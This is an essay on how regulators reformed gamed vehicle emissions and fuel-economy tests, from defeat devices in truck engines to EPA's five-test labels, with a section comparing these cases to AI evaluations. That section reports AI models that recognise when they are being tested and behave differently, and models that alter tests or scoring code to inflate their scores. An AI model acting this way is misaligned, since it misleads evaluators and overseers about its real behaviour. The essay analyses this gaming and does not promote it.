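# How Regulators Revise Gamed Vehicle Tests, and What It Means for AI Evaluations

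## Vehicle tests, AI evaluations and how either can be gamed

Governments limit the pollution and fuel use of new vehicles, and they rely mainly on laboratory tests to check that manufacturers comply. A technician puts the car's driven wheels on a dynamometer, a set of rollers that works like a treadmill, and a driver follows a display that shows the required speed for every second of the test. The laboratory collects the exhaust, measures the pollutants in it and calculates fuel use from the carbon it contains. Similarly, developers of artificial intelligence (AI) and outside organizations test AI models by giving each model the same tasks and scoring the results. In both fields, products have done well on the standard test but worse in use, and an industry had come to depend on the test before anyone began replacing it.

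### Why a vehicle test follows a fixed cycle

The test cycle is the sequence of speeds that the driver follows. It is part of the test protocol, a larger set of rules that also covers the room temperature, the preparation of the car and the scoring. The protocol includes an outdoor "coast-down" test, which the European Environment Agency (EEA), an EU body, describes in its guide *Explaining road transport emissions* (2016). A driver lets the car roll to a stop out of gear while instruments record speed and distance. Engineers use that record to calculate the resistance of air and tyres, then set the laboratory's rollers to reproduce it. A favourable choice in the coast-down test therefore affects every later laboratory measurement.

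A vehicle test needs a fixed driving cycle so that two laboratories get the same result for the same car, and so that buyers can compare cars tested in different laboratories. The United Nations' *Global technical regulation No. 15* (2014) set out the Worldwide Harmonised Light Vehicles Test Procedure (WLTP), the laboratory test that the EU now uses. It requires results that are repeatable, reproducible and representative of real driving. Representativeness is hard to reconcile with the other two requirements, because real driving includes headwinds, hills, cold mornings and impatient drivers, all of which make two runs harder to compare. Even indoors, the test has to allow some variation, and the regulation set wider tolerances than the best laboratories needed so that less well-equipped ones could run it too.

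The drawback of a fixed cycle is that engineers can develop a car for it, because they know in advance how hard the engine will have to work at each moment and how long the car will stand still. Manufacturers have good reason to do this because the European Commission uses the official carbon dioxide (CO2) values to decide whether they meet their legal targets, and several European countries tax cars by the same values. In the United States, the government uses the test results for the fuel-economy label on the car window, the fleet-wide fuel-economy standards and a "gas guzzler" tax.

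### Who approves a vehicle

An American manufacturer needs a certificate of conformity from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) before it can sell a vehicle, as EPA's *Overview of Certification and Compliance for Vehicles and Engines* explains. The manufacturer does most of the testing. It sorts its vehicles into groups with similar engines and emissions, tests the configuration in each group that it expects to pollute most, and reports the results. The test vehicle is usually a pre-production prototype, according to *How Vehicles Are Tested*, a page on the US government's fuel-economy site. EPA then repeats about 15% of the tests itself, according to its *Fuel Economy and EV Range Testing*. It has chosen roughly two thirds of these at random and targeted the rest, often because a model used new technology or had passed by a small margin, as TransportPolicy's *US: Compliance and Enforcement*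 describes. A vehicle that fails two valid tests gets no certificate.

In the mid-1970s the EPA found that manufacturers were sometimes building cars that missed the emissions standards their certified prototypes had met, so it began ordering unannounced tests of vehicles straight off the assembly line. Later it moved most of this effort to cars already on the road, which it borrows from their owners for a small payment. If those cars fail, the manufacturer may have to recall the model at its own expense. But the agency ran these checks with the same procedures as the original certification, so a car that polluted heavily only outside the test conditions could pass both.

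Europe uses type approval, in which a national authority approves a model before sale and the approval holds across the EU. *The EU's response to the "dieselgate" scandal* (European Court of Auditors, 2019) describes how the authority usually leaves testing to accredited "technical services", which test vehicles in their own laboratories or on the manufacturer's premises. One vehicle represents the whole type. The report also lists the findings of a European Parliament inquiry, which criticised the lack of checks on vehicles after approval and the lack of specific EU oversight of the national authorities. New legislation has since addressed both, but for most of the NEDC's life, a European manufacturer whose model had passed its test had little reason to expect another one.

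### The real-world gap

Researchers express the difference between test and road as the real-world gap, the percentage by which emissions or fuel use on the road exceed the official value:

gap = (road value − official value) ÷ official value × 100

Suppose a car has an official value of 100 grams of CO2 per kilometre and emits 137 grams on the road. The gap, measured as a share of the official value, is 37%. Dividing by the road value instead would give 27%. CO2 is proportional to fuel burned, so the owner also buys 37% more fuel than the official figure implies.

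The example is close to what happened. In *On the way to 'real-world' CO2 values?*, Díaz, Tietge and Dornoff (2026) put the average European gap at 4% for cars registered in 2001 and about 37% for those registered in 2016. Nearly all of these cars were approved on the New European Driving Cycle (NEDC), which the WLTP replaced between 2017 and 2020. The road values for those years come from fuel logs that motorists entered on a German website. For newer cars, the researchers can also use on-board meters.

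The gap between official and on-road emissions does the most harm when it grows or differs between manufacturers. If every car emitted 37% more than its official value, the official ranking of cars would still be right, and a 10% cut in the laboratory would mean a 10% cut on the road. But the European Court of Auditors cites an estimate that official CO2 values for new cars fell by almost 31% between 2001 and 2016 while emissions on the road fell by 9%, so most of the official reduction did not occur on the road.

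The size of a gap does not reveal its cause. Some of it comes from the way people drive, which no manufacturer controls.

### Four ways a test result and real performance come apart

Gaming here means raising a test result without a matching improvement in what the test is meant to measure, whether or not anyone breaks a rule. A test can also mislead without gaming because it is out of date. Regulators introduced the NEDC's urban part in 1970 and added faster driving in 1990, when cars were lighter and less powerful. The test's accelerations are gentle and its speeds often constant, and the EEA notes that it typically puts too little load on a modern engine. A manufacturer that followed every instruction in good faith would therefore still have got a flattering figure.

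Most manufacturers also used the protocol's flexibilities, the choices that the rules left to them. For example, the coast-down rules did not specify the road surface, so a manufacturer could pick a smooth one and record less rolling resistance. The EEA cites a 2012 study for the European Commission which estimated that using every freedom in the coast-down test lowered the CO2 result by about 4.5%. *Vehicle emissions testing*, by the Committee on Climate Change, the UK's climate advisers, adds that manufacturers could bake or shave the tyres to reduce friction and leave out heavy equipment such as the stereo. The protocol permitted all of this, although customers do not get the shaved tyres. *From laboratory to road* (2014), a white paper by the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research group that did much to document the gap, states that its analysis is not meant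 to incriminate the manufacturers.

Tuning to the cycle, by contrast, changes the car on sale. One example is a system that switches the engine off whenever the car stands still. Idling takes up 20.4% of the NEDC's time, but only 7.3% of the CADC's, a research cycle built from records of European driving. The system saves fuel on the road too, but it gets credit on the NEDC for far more time standing still than it would on the CADC. It is hard to call this dishonest, and a regulator who wanted to discourage it would have to change the cycle.

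Tuning can also do real damage, and it is then harder to distinguish from cheating. In figures reproduced by the EEA, "Euro 1" diesel cars, built to the EU limits of 1992, emitted up to 40% more nitrogen oxides on the CADC than on the NEDC. For diesels built to the Euro 6 limits of 2014, the CADC result was almost five times the NEDC result. The NEDC's age alone cannot explain why the gap grew so much. Manufacturers had tuned newer engines and exhaust treatment much more closely to the official test conditions, though the comparison cannot separate lawful calibration from unlawful calibration.

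The unlawful kind is legally called a defeat device. For heavy vehicles, *§ 86.004-2 Definitions* in the Code of Federal Regulations defines this as any auxiliary control that makes the emission control system less effective in conditions reasonably expected in normal driving. Exceptions include controls that protect the vehicle from damage or accident, controls that an engine needs in order to start, and controls for conditions that the official test substantially includes. The best-known case is Volkswagen's software, which detected laboratory tests and reduced emission control everywhere else. But a device can meet the American definition without being able to detect a test. For example, a control that weakened exhaust treatment at ordinary motorway speeds would qualify if no exception applied.

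The causes need different remedies. A more realistic driving cycle fixes an outdated test and reduces the reward for tuning vehicles to the test. It does not stop manufacturers from using a smooth track for coast-down tests, and it does very little about software that can recognise the new cycle as easily as the old one.

### AI evaluations

An AI evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how it tends to behave. Many evaluations use a benchmark, a fixed and shared set of tasks with a scoring rule, which serves much the same purpose as a vehicle test cycle. One popular benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, gives models real software projects with known bugs to fix. In a late 2025 note, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) describes evaluations as combining automatic grading with tasks that correspond to real-world problems, so that evaluators can assess models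 at scale.

Developers evaluate their own AI models, and government institutes such as NIST and independent research organisations such as METR evaluate them too. Customers compare models by their published scores, and developers use safety evaluations to help decide whether to release a model and with what safeguards. The EU's AI Act also requires companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them. Many of the published figures come from the company that made the model, as they do for American cars, but no agency routinely repeats 15% of the AI tests, as one does for the cars.

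Each of the vehicle problems has an AI counterpart. A benchmark of short, self-contained questions becomes outdated when people start to use models for projects that last for days. Leaderboard rules can also leave a flexibility open. *Defeat Devices in AI Systems* (Ferrara, 2026) recounts that in April 2025 Meta entered an experimental version of its Llama-4 Maverick model on LMArena, which ranks models by head-to-head comparisons, and released a different version to the public. The closest counterpart to tuning for the cycle is contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data, though this can happen by accident, which is hardly possible with a car. The counterpart of a defeat device is a model that can tell when it is being tested, an ability called evaluation awareness, and behaves differently in the test than in use.

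Ferrara classes the last three as defeat devices, defined by detection of the test, a concealed change in behaviour and a favourable gap. The likeness is real, but the cases need different remedies. LMArena said that Meta had interpreted its submission policy differently from how LMArena intended, and announced changes to the policy. A clearer rule about which version a company may enter deals with most of that problem, but no submission rule will stop a model from recognising a test.

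Unlike cars, AI models find loopholes on their own. METR's researchers saw models raise their scores by altering the tests or the scoring code. NIST counts such a result as cheating if it violates the evaluator's intent, whether or not the model understood the rules. A developer can therefore get an inflated score without anyone at the company intending it.

### The cost of moving first

A company that adopts a stricter test alone reports a worse number than its rivals. Suppose two manufacturers each sell a car that emits 137 grams of CO2 per kilometre on the road but has an official value of 100. If one of them stops using the smooth track and shaved tyres, its official value rises to 115, even though the car is as clean as before. Buyers, tax offices and the authority that checks its CO2 target then see a car 15% worse than the rival's. Both companies might prefer a test that the public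 believed, but neither will go first. Economists call this a collective action problem.

A vehicle regulator can avoid this problem by changing the rules for everyone. According to the preamble to an EU regulation on the WLTP (published on EUR-Lex), manufacturers should not exploit test tolerances, and the regulation corrects results for the effect of those tolerances to keep a level playing field. Honest manufacturers are then not at a disadvantage, at least on tolerances.

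AI developers face the same problem with less help. NIST observes that loopholes in an evaluation in effect penalise models that follow the intent of the instructions more closely. A developer that closes the loopholes, or discards questions its model may have seen in training, publishes a lower score beside rivals' scores from the easier version. LMArena could revise the rules for every company on its own leaderboard, but it does not control the other benchmarks those companies choose to report.

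## Truck engines in the United States: highway pollution the test did not see

EPA also used a fixed cycle to certify the diesel engines in heavy trucks. In October 1998, seven manufacturers settled federal charges that they had cheated on the test. The government alleged that 1.3 million of their engines passed it but on the highway emitted up to three times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides (NOx), which contribute to smog and acid rain. The Department of Justice put the excess at more than 1.3 million tons in 1998 alone, or 6% of that year's NOx from cars, trucks and industry (*DOJ, EPA Announce One Billion Dollar Settlement With Diesel Engine Industry*, 1998). The seven companies held 95% of the market, so the settlement changed the test for almost the whole industry.

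### Clean in town, economical on the highway

EPA certifies a heavy diesel engine by itself, before it goes into a truck. The engine runs on a dynamometer through the Federal Test Procedure, a 20-minute cycle that imitates stop-and-go city driving. At the time of the settlement, the limit was 4 grams of NOx per brake horsepower-hour of work done by the engine.

A truck engine's fuel economy and NOx emissions depend partly on when its computer injects the fuel. Early injection gets more work out of each gallon, but the fuel burns hotter and forms more NOx. Late injection produces less NOx but uses more fuel. *United States of America v. Caterpillar, Inc* (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 2002) summarises the government's case that the manufacturers' software kept the cleaner timing for the test cycle and changed it on the highway, where NOx rose to two or three times the 4-gram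 limit.

*Regulating by Litigation* (Morriss, Yandle and Dorchak, 2004), a law review article written with funding from Caterpillar, cites an EPA estimate that early injection improved fuel economy by 4–8%. One large trucking company estimated that losing 3–4% of its fuel economy would cost it at least $3 million, according to *EPA Fines Engine Makers*, an article in the trade newspaper Transport Topics. A manufacturer that gave up early injection while its rivals kept it would have had to sell an engine that used more fuel than theirs.

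### How EPA found it

EPA found the problem by testing an engine outside the test cycle. Margo Oge, who ran the agency's Office of Mobile Sources, gave her account in Transport Topics' *'EPA Betrayed Us'*. In 1997 one company's engine failed its emissions test, and the company had to let EPA examine it. EPA staff tested the engine more rigorously than usual and found that it polluted far more than it should. They also began using "rovers", instruments that measure a truck's emissions while it drives. When they questioned other manufacturers, they realised the practice was common.

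EPA then gave the manufacturers only conditional certificates for their 1998 engines. A Volvo vice president told Transport Topics that fighting the case would have taken at least two years and required returning to court each year to get the engines certified. A vice president at Mack complained that EPA had "held a gun to our head". All the companies settled but continued to deny that they had broken the law.

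### What EPA had known

The manufacturers argued that the 4-gram limit applied only in the conditions that the test cycle represented. In other conditions, they said, the law banned only defeat devices, and they denied having any. They could point to a 1972 paper about similar controls in cars, which Morriss and colleagues quote. In it, EPA staff advised against rejecting a vehicle for its emissions outside the test and recommended revising the test instead.

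They also said that EPA had known about the timing for years, and there is good evidence that some of its staff had. Morriss and colleagues list the incidents that investigators for the House Commerce Committee collected:

- In June 1991 Mercedes-Benz showed EPA officials data from a competitor's engine whose injection timing advanced once it had run for longer than the test cycle. An EPA employee who reviewed the data concluded that manufacturers were using electronic controls to tailor engines to the test.
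- A month later a programmer told the agency that he had been hired to write defeat-device code for Detroit Diesel.
- In 1994 EPA officials attended a meeting where engineers presented results from a European test that differed sharply from the American ones.

Oge replied that EPA had not known what the manufacturers were doing until 1997, and that none of them had disclosed these controls, though the law required it. But according to Transport Topics' *House Panel Probes EPA's Actions*, EPA conceded to Congress that outsiders had given it indications of this for many years, and that in 1990 a company had reported a competitor. EPA said it had investigated the competitor and found nothing unusual, and that it had seen no sign of widespread use of the controls before 1997.

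In its final report, the committee called EPA "grossly negligent" for leaving a flawed test in place, according to Heavy Duty Trucking's *House Report Blasts EPA Over Truck Emissions* (2000). The committee did not decide whether the manufacturers had broken the law, and it predicted no clear winner at a trial. The report came from a Republican committee in an election year, but the specific warnings are hard to dismiss. They suggest that EPA could have started to fix the test about six years earlier. They do not make the software lawful, because a rival's report does not fulfill a company's own duty to disclose a control.

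### From a line to a region

The settlement took the form of consent decrees, which are agreements that a court approves and can enforce. The decrees kept the old federal test cycle and added new tests alongside it. The old cycle can be drawn as a single winding line on a graph of engine speed against load, or how hard the engine is pulling. The line runs mostly through the speeds and loads used in city driving. Engineers could tune the engine for low NOx along the line and for low fuel use everywhere else.

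The first addition was the "Euro III" test, which the decrees took from a 1997 European Commission proposal. The engine runs steadily at each of 13 combinations of speed and load, and the weighted average of the results must meet a limit. This test covers highway driving much better, but engineers can tune for 13 known points as easily as for a known line.

The decrees therefore limited emissions between the points as well. The technical appendix to Volvo's decree, *United States of America v. Volvo Truck Corporation* (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia), sets out the method. The 13 results defined a surface over the middle of the map, and its height at any spot set the NOx limit there, with a 5% allowance because values between the points were estimated. EPA could pick up to three extra points. If an engine's average was below the limit, the whole surface rose in proportion,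 so that a manufacturer did not face tighter limits between the points for building a cleaner engine.

The "not-to-exceed" limit was simpler and covered more of the map, leaving out only low engine speeds and light loads, broadly those below 30% of the engine's maximum. Within the region it covered, average NOx over any period of at least 30 seconds had to stay under a ceiling, which in the final phase was 1.25 times the main limit. At certification, the manufacturer only had to state that its engines would comply in all normal driving. EPA could then check an engine in a laboratory or on the road, at any temperature or altitude a truck might normally encounter.

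A region is harder to design for than a line, partly because a cycle allows averaging. Suppose an engine does half its work in the federal cycle at 2 grams and half at 6 grams. Its average is 4 grams and it passes. Under a not-to-exceed limit of 5 grams, the same engine fails if it spends 30 seconds at 6. The engineer also has to deal with every combination of load, slope and weather. In a court filing that Morriss and colleagues quote, the chief engineer of General Motors, which made trucks but not heavy engines, complained that an engine climbing a steep hill into the wind, fully loaded on a hot day, had to meet the same limit as one running almost empty downhill. That describes the difficulty fairly, but trucks do climb hills fully loaded, and the old test had let manufacturers ignore their emissions when they did. A limit of this kind is also much harder to evade with software that recognises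 a test, because it applies whether or not anyone is running one.

Volvo also had to test trucks already in use, almost two decades before the EU required road tests for new cars. The government would choose about three engine families from each model year, and Volvo would borrow at least four trucks with each engine from at least two sources, such as customers' fleets. The heaviest trucks had to drive the same route twice, once at a total weight of about 60,000 pounds and once at about 80,000. Volvo had to report emissions and injection timing for every second of the drive, and the driver was not allowed to see which readings the instruments were taking.

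The limits tightened in steps. For Volvo's heaviest truck engines they were as follows, in grams of NOx per brake horsepower-hour (the 2002 figures also include most hydrocarbons):

| Date of manufacture | Federal cycle | Euro III average | Not-to-exceed limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 31 December 1998 | 4.0 | none | none |
| From 31 December 1998 | 4.0 | 6.0 | 7.0 |
| From 1 October 2002 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 3.125 |

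For almost four years, the new steady-speed limit was 50 percent higher than the limit on the old cycle. Volvo had told the government that removing its timing strategies immediately would damage the engines so much that nobody would buy them. EPA accepted the higher limit temporarily, and in exchange the manufacturers agreed to meet the 2004 standard (2.5 grams) 15 months early.

### Nearly the whole market at once

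The settlement cost the companies more than $1 billion, but only $83.4 million was civil penalties, a quarter of which went to California. EPA expected the companies to spend over $850 million on cleaner engines, new tests and repairs to old engines, and they promised another $109.5 million for research and other projects to reduce NOx. For engines already on the road, they had to supply free kits that would reduce NOx, to be fitted when a workshop next rebuilt the engine. They had to recall only some pickup trucks.

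"The companies that dominate this single industry are coming together," Attorney General Janet Reno said in her *Prepared Remarks* (1998). Most of the industry had to give up early injection on the same dates, which largely removed the disadvantage of moving first. Detailed terms in the decrees also protected this equal treatment. For example, Volvo's decree provided for a separate limit on bursts of pollution during hard acceleration, which EPA could revise by agreement only if all the manufacturers covered by the limit consented.

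A manufacturer that missed the 2002 deadline could still sell its engines if it paid a "non-conformance penalty" on each one. EPA set these penalties to match what compliance cost the other companies, so that no company would profit from being late. For heavy engines that emitted between 3.0 and 3.5 grams, the final amounts ranged from $3,640 to $6,946.

The settlement also took effect much faster than an ordinary regulation would have. The Clean Air Act requires about four years' notice before a new standard for heavy engines takes effect. The first new limits in Volvo's decree applied to engines built from 1 November 1998, ten days after the government filed the decree. Morriss and colleagues object that EPA used the lawsuit to avoid a public debate about costs and to avoid admitting that its own test was inadequate. Their objection is fair with regard to trucking companies, which would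 pay much of the cost and could comment on the draft decrees but had no part in negotiating them. When trucking companies later challenged the 2004 standard itself, a federal appeals court rejected the challenge, holding that, because of the decrees, they had not shown that the standard was what raised their costs.

Coverage was also incomplete. Navistar, one of the seven, got different terms. According to the notice in the Federal Register (1998), it had to cut NOx by at least 40,000 tons beyond what the law required, but could choose between early compliance and other projects. Mercedes-Benz had not been accused and had signed nothing, so it could sell engines built to the old 4-gram standard through 2003, at lower prices than its American competitors. Sales of its main heavy engine rose from 1,764 in 2002 to more than 10,000 in the first eight months of 2003, according to Morriss and colleagues.

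After the settlement, EPA issued much stricter regulations, which bind every manufacturer. Cooke (2026), in *Diesel Emission Controls Work…Which Is Why They Are Under Attack*, credits the scandal with making those rules possible. But a later government can withdraw a regulation, and in 2026 EPA proposed to repeal pollution standards for heavy trucks. In NRDC's *Coalition Comments on EPA's Proposed Repeal of Heavy Duty Truck Pollution Standards* (2026), environmental groups object in particular to removing "derates", which reduce an engine's power if its emission controls are not working or lack the fluid they need. The groups warn that NOx can rise as much as a hundredfold without that fluid.

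### What truck buyers paid

On 24 September 1999, well before the 2002 engines arrived, more than 100 trucking companies and owner-drivers sued six of the manufacturers for fraud, breach of warranty and unfair business practices. The plaintiffs, most of them small Californian businesses, had bought engines with a government certificate and now expected to pay for the correction. According to Heavy Duty Trucking's *Truck Owners Sue Engine Makers Over EPA Settlement* (1999), they wanted compensation for the cost of the retrofits, the extra fuel and wear they expected, lost resale value and time off the road. They also asked the court to stop the manufacturers from passing the penalties on to customers.

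Most manufacturers' 2002 engines met the new limit with exhaust gas recirculation, which feeds some of the exhaust back into the cylinders to lower the combustion temperature. Morriss and colleagues report that the new engines cost $3,000 to $5,000 more than the previous year's and that several makers' models used 3–5% more fuel. Buyers worried at least as much about the engines' reliability. All ten trucking companies that the US Government Accountability Office interviewed said prototypes had arrived too late for proper testing.

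Many trucking companies therefore bought trucks early, kept old ones longer or bought used ones. Orders for new trucks exceeded 70,000 in the first quarter of 2002, up from 38,000 a year earlier. Orders overstate early buying, because a company could reserve a truck for little or no money and cancel later. Actual sales in March 2002 were lower than in March 2001. Still, EPA allowed for 37,500 early purchases, and the manufacturers predicted 48,000. Early buying reduced the benefit to the public, because a truck bought just before the deadline could keep polluting at the old rate for ten years or more.

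### Why the court refused a delay

In 2002, Caterpillar and Detroit Diesel asked the court to postpone the October deadline. Caterpillar also sought help in Congress and got House Speaker Dennis Hastert involved, the trade publication Work Truck reported. To change a consent decree, the companies had to show that conditions had changed unexpectedly and that compliance had become much more onerous or would now harm the public.

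The manufacturers' main argument was cost. EPA had once estimated that the 2.5-gram standard would add $300 to $800 to the cost of an engine. By 2002 its estimate was $8,943, and the manufacturers' was $14,189. EPA replied that its two estimates started from different baselines. The first was for going from 4 grams to 2.5 in an engine that already complied with the law, while the second started from the 6 grams that the manufacturers' engines actually emitted. The cost of the change in the standard alone had risen by 22%. The District Court accepted this explanation, under which most of the apparent increase was the cost of removing the alleged defeat devices.

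The judge also found that the companies had foreseen the risk. They had agreed to penalties for late engines and to a clause under which financial difficulty would not excuse a delay. In June 2001, EPA had refused to move the deadline, but the companies waited months before starting a formal dispute while they profited from the rush to buy old engines. Caterpillar had told investors that the penalties would have a "relatively immaterial impact this year".

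The companies also argued that early purchases would eliminate most of the public benefit. EPA had projected a reduction of 1.2 million tons of NOx over 25 years. When it recalculated using many of the manufacturers' assumptions, but not their forecast of early purchases, it still projected a reduction of 1.01 million tons.

By then some competitors wanted the deadline enforced. Cummins had announced in April 2001 that it would comply, and a year later it received the first certificate for a compliant engine. It told the court that a delay would put it at a severe competitive disadvantage. The judge agreed that a delay would take away the level playing field the decrees had promised to companies that had invested in time to meet the deadline. He refused both requests on 5 September 2002.

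The judge also declined to hear Caterpillar's complaint about its rivals' engines. EPA had allowed those engines to reduce or switch off exhaust gas recirculation in some conditions, for instance to prevent overheating, and Caterpillar called that a defeat device. EPA had objected to such controls in January 2001 and approved limited use only after the manufacturers improved their designs. The judge ruled that Caterpillar could not use its own decree to contest another company's certificate, so he never decided whether the exceptions were justified. The dispute shows how much even a limit over a whole region depends on the exceptions a regulator grants.

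Caterpillar abandoned exhaust gas recirculation in March 2001 for a technology that would also suit its construction machinery, although it knew the technology would not be ready in time. The company sold interim engines instead and paid more than $54 million in penalties over 2002 and 2003. Detroit Diesel, which had asked for the same delay, was selling a compliant engine before the deadline.

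## American fuel-economy labels: a new test for buyers, the old one for the law

The truck settlements changed the tests that engines had to pass. When EPA revised its fuel-economy figures for cars eight years later, it changed only the numbers that buyers see on the window sticker. It left the test it uses to check whether manufacturers meet their legal fuel-economy standards almost as it was in 1975.

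### Two tests from another era

Labels on new American cars have shown city and highway fuel economy, in miles per gallon (mpg), since the late 1970s. The city figure came from the car version of the Federal Test Procedure, an 11-mile driving cycle designed in the mid-1960s to represent a commute in Los Angeles. The highway figure came from a 10-mile cycle that EPA developed in 1974, when the national speed limit was 55 mph, with a top speed of no more than 60 mph. Laboratories ran both tests at about 75°F with the air conditioning off.

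By 1984 EPA had data showing that drivers got fewer miles per gallon than the labels stated, so it cut every city result by 10% and every highway result by 22%, starting with the 1985 model year. This was quick and needed no new tests, but it corrected only the average gap between the labels and real driving. A car that used far more fuel than its rivals in hot weather or at high speed got the same percentage cuts.

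Driving then became even less like the tests. According to EPA's *Fuel Economy Labeling of Motor Vehicles* (2006), about 28% of miles were driven above 60 mph, and a third fell outside the speeds and accelerations of both tests. Only about a fifth of driving took place between 70 and 80°F. Work Truck's *EPA to Revise Mileage Estimates* (2006) reports that consumers complained they could not match the advertised figures. In 2005 Congress ordered EPA to account for higher speed limits, faster acceleration, temperature and air conditioning.

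### Tests borrowed from pollution control

EPA already had most of what it needed, because it had created three more tests in the 1990s to control pollution. In 1990 Congress had told the agency to check whether its emissions test reflected actual driving. Researchers put instruments in some cars and followed others in "chase cars" that recorded how people drove. In Baltimore, 18% of driving fell outside the range of the city test. EPA also found that manufacturers had often designed their emission controls for the test conditions and neglected other conditions.

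In the best-known example, General Motors (GM) agreed in November 1995 to spend about $45 million to settle charges that it had put defeat devices in 470,000 Cadillacs, according to the Justice Department's *U.S. Announces $45 Million Clean Air Settlement with GM* (1995). Owners had complained of stalling, so GM designed a computer chip that gave the engine extra fuel whenever the heating or cooling was on. This raised carbon monoxide emissions to as much as 10 grams per mile, against a limit of 3.4. The settlement included an $11 million fine, more than $25 million to recall and repair the cars, and up to $8.75 million for projects to offset the pollution.

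GM replied, in a statement published by WardsAuto, that the cars met every standard on the official test, which did not require the air conditioning to be on. It described extra fuelling as normal engineering practice but conceded that emissions rose more in the Cadillac than in most vehicles. The government thought the extra fuel should flow only while the air conditioner's compressor was running. GM settled, so no court decided the point. GM had a real fault to fix, but it tied the remedy to a switch that was off during the official test, so the test did not measure the extra pollution.

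EPA had published its review of the test in May 1993, a few months before it found the problem in the Cadillacs, so the Cadillac case did not cause the new tests. EPA's *Motor Vehicle Emissions Federal Test Procedure Revisions* (1996) added one test for aggressive driving and another for air conditioning. EPA set the new limits to be about as strict as the existing ones, to correct the test without also tightening the standard. It had proposed to start with the 1998 model year but moved the start to 2000 after manufacturers supplied more data, including measurements on 32 newer vehicles. Each large manufacturer had to bring 40% of its cars and lighter trucks into compliance in 2000, 80% in 2001 and all of them by 2002. Heavier pickups and SUVs followed two years later. EPA expected the rule to cut carbon monoxide from these vehicles by 11% and nitrogen oxides by 9%.

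A separate 1992 rule had already introduced a cold-weather test. But EPA used all three only to measure pollutants and still based the fuel-economy label on the two original tests.

### What the five tests measure

The 2006 rule brought the five tests together:

| Test | What it adds | Average speed (mph) | Top speed (mph) | Fastest acceleration (mph per second) | Temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
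| City | Stop-and-go driving, with cold and warm starts | 21 | 58 | 3.3 | 75°F |
| Highway | Fairly steady rural driving with a warm engine | 48 | 60 | 3.3 | 75°F |
| Aggressive driving | High speeds and rapid changes of speed | 48 | 80 | 8.5 | 75°F |
| Air conditioning | Cooling the car in heat, sun and humidity | 22 | 55 | 5.1 | 95°F |
| Cold start | The city cycle in winter | 21 | 58 | 3.3 | 20°F |

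Both label figures draw on all five tests. EPA weights the results by how often each condition occurs in average city or highway driving. It then subtracts 9.5% for factors that laboratory rollers cannot reproduce, such as hills, wind, rough roads and soft tyres.

Manufacturers had also been able to choose whether to turn on the heater and defroster during the cold test. In a trial of three vehicles for EPA, turning them on cut fuel economy by 6% to 18%, with the largest loss in a hybrid. One organisation pointed out that a manufacturer that chose realistic settings might be at a disadvantage to one that did not. The car industry asked EPA to wait for better data on how drivers use their heaters. EPA made the heater compulsory anyway, partly to "prevent gaming of the test procedure", and specified the settings. With manual controls, for example, the technician selects the hottest air, then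 turns the fan to maximum after about two minutes and to its lowest setting after about eight.

### Lower figures for everyone at once

City figures fell by about 12% on average and highway figures by about 8%. Figures for the most efficient cars fell the most, by up to 30% in the city and 25% on the highway. Many of these cars were hybrids, which recover energy when they brake. They recover less of it when drivers brake hard, and the old tests included only gentle braking. Hybrids are also more sensitive to cold weather and air conditioning, as EPA (2006) explained in a fact sheet. The uniform discount of 1985 had therefore overstated the fuel economy of hybrids relative to ordinary cars, although their manufacturers had done nothing wrong.

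Every manufacturer switched to the new method with the 2008 model year, so none had to publish lower figures while its rivals kept the old ones. But in early 2007, the first 2008 models were on sale beside 2007 models whose labels still showed the higher, old-method figures. Until 1 June, EPA let manufacturers add the old-method figures to the new labels in small print. Labels on 2008 and 2009 models also had to mention the new method. ACEEE's *New EPA Fuel Economy Estimates for Cars and Light Trucks* (2007), a fact sheet from an energy-efficiency research group, warned buyers not to compare the new labels directly with those of earlier years.

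EPA published the rule on 27 December 2006, and manufacturers could legally start selling 2008 models six days later. That left no time to run new tests, so for model years 2008 to 2010 EPA let manufacturers run only the two old tests and convert the results with a formula. EPA had derived the formula by calculating five-test results from data on 615 recent vehicles and fitting a line through them. Under the formula, two cars with the same old city result got the same new city figure, even if one used much less fuel in the cold.

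The five-test method became compulsory in 2011, but with a large exception. Manufacturers already had to run all five tests on some vehicles to certify their emissions. If a vehicle's fuel economy in those tests was no more than 4% below the formula's estimate for city driving and 5% below it for highway driving, the manufacturer could keep using the formula for the whole group of similar vehicles. EPA expected only 4% of groups to miss the city threshold and 13% to miss the highway one. Manufacturers could also run all five tests on a car they expected to beat the formula's estimate, so a better-than-average car could earn a higher figure even though a slightly worse one could keep the average.

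These concessions made the change cheap. EPA estimated that it would cost the whole industry $663,000 to $752,000 a year until 2010 and about $1.4 million to $1.7 million a year after that. It expected manufacturers to run only about 170 to 210 extra tests a year. The estimate covered testing, laboratories and computer systems, but not sales that manufacturers might lose because their labels showed lower fuel economy.

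### Two official numbers for one car

The 2006 rule did not change the test for Corporate Average Fuel Economy (CAFE), the legal standard for the average fuel economy of the vehicles a manufacturer sells. The Energy Policy and Conservation Act of 1975 requires EPA to measure passenger cars for CAFE with the procedures in place in 1975 or ones that give comparable results, so EPA could not have substituted the five tests without a change in the law. A similar provision governs the test for the "gas guzzler" tax.

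Suppose a car gets 30 mpg in the city test and 40 mpg in the highway test. Under the 1985 discounts, its label would have shown 27 and 31. With the average reductions of 2008, it would show about 24 and 29. CAFE still uses the test figures of 30 and 40.

Keeping the label test separate from the legal test made reform easier. Lower label figures did not push any manufacturer below its legal standard, and regulators did not have to convert the old standard to a new test, as the EU later had to do for the WLTP. EPA could also revise the label again, and for the 2017 model year it updated the formula with data from newer vehicles, which lowered some figures by 1 or 2 mpg, according to EPA's *Basic Information on Fuel Economy Labeling*. It also recalculated the figures on the government's website for models back to 2011 so buyers could compare old and new cars.

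The legal number, however, means little to drivers. In 2006 the standard for cars was 27.5 mpg, but a manufacturer could meet it with cars whose labels averaged well below that. Keeping the old test also weakened the incentive to save fuel in conditions it left out. Under the 2006 rules, a manufacturer that fitted a more efficient air conditioner could earn a better label by running the full tests, but got no benefit in the CAFE test, which ran with the air conditioner off.

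### An old test more than a gamed one

Gaming probably explains only a small part of the gap between the old fuel-economy labels and real-world mileage. EPA attributed the gap mainly to speed, acceleration, temperature and accessories, though it did not estimate how much gaming had added. Some of the gap existed from the start, because engineers limited acceleration in the test cycles to 3.3 mph per second, the most the rollers of the time could handle, even though drivers already accelerated faster.

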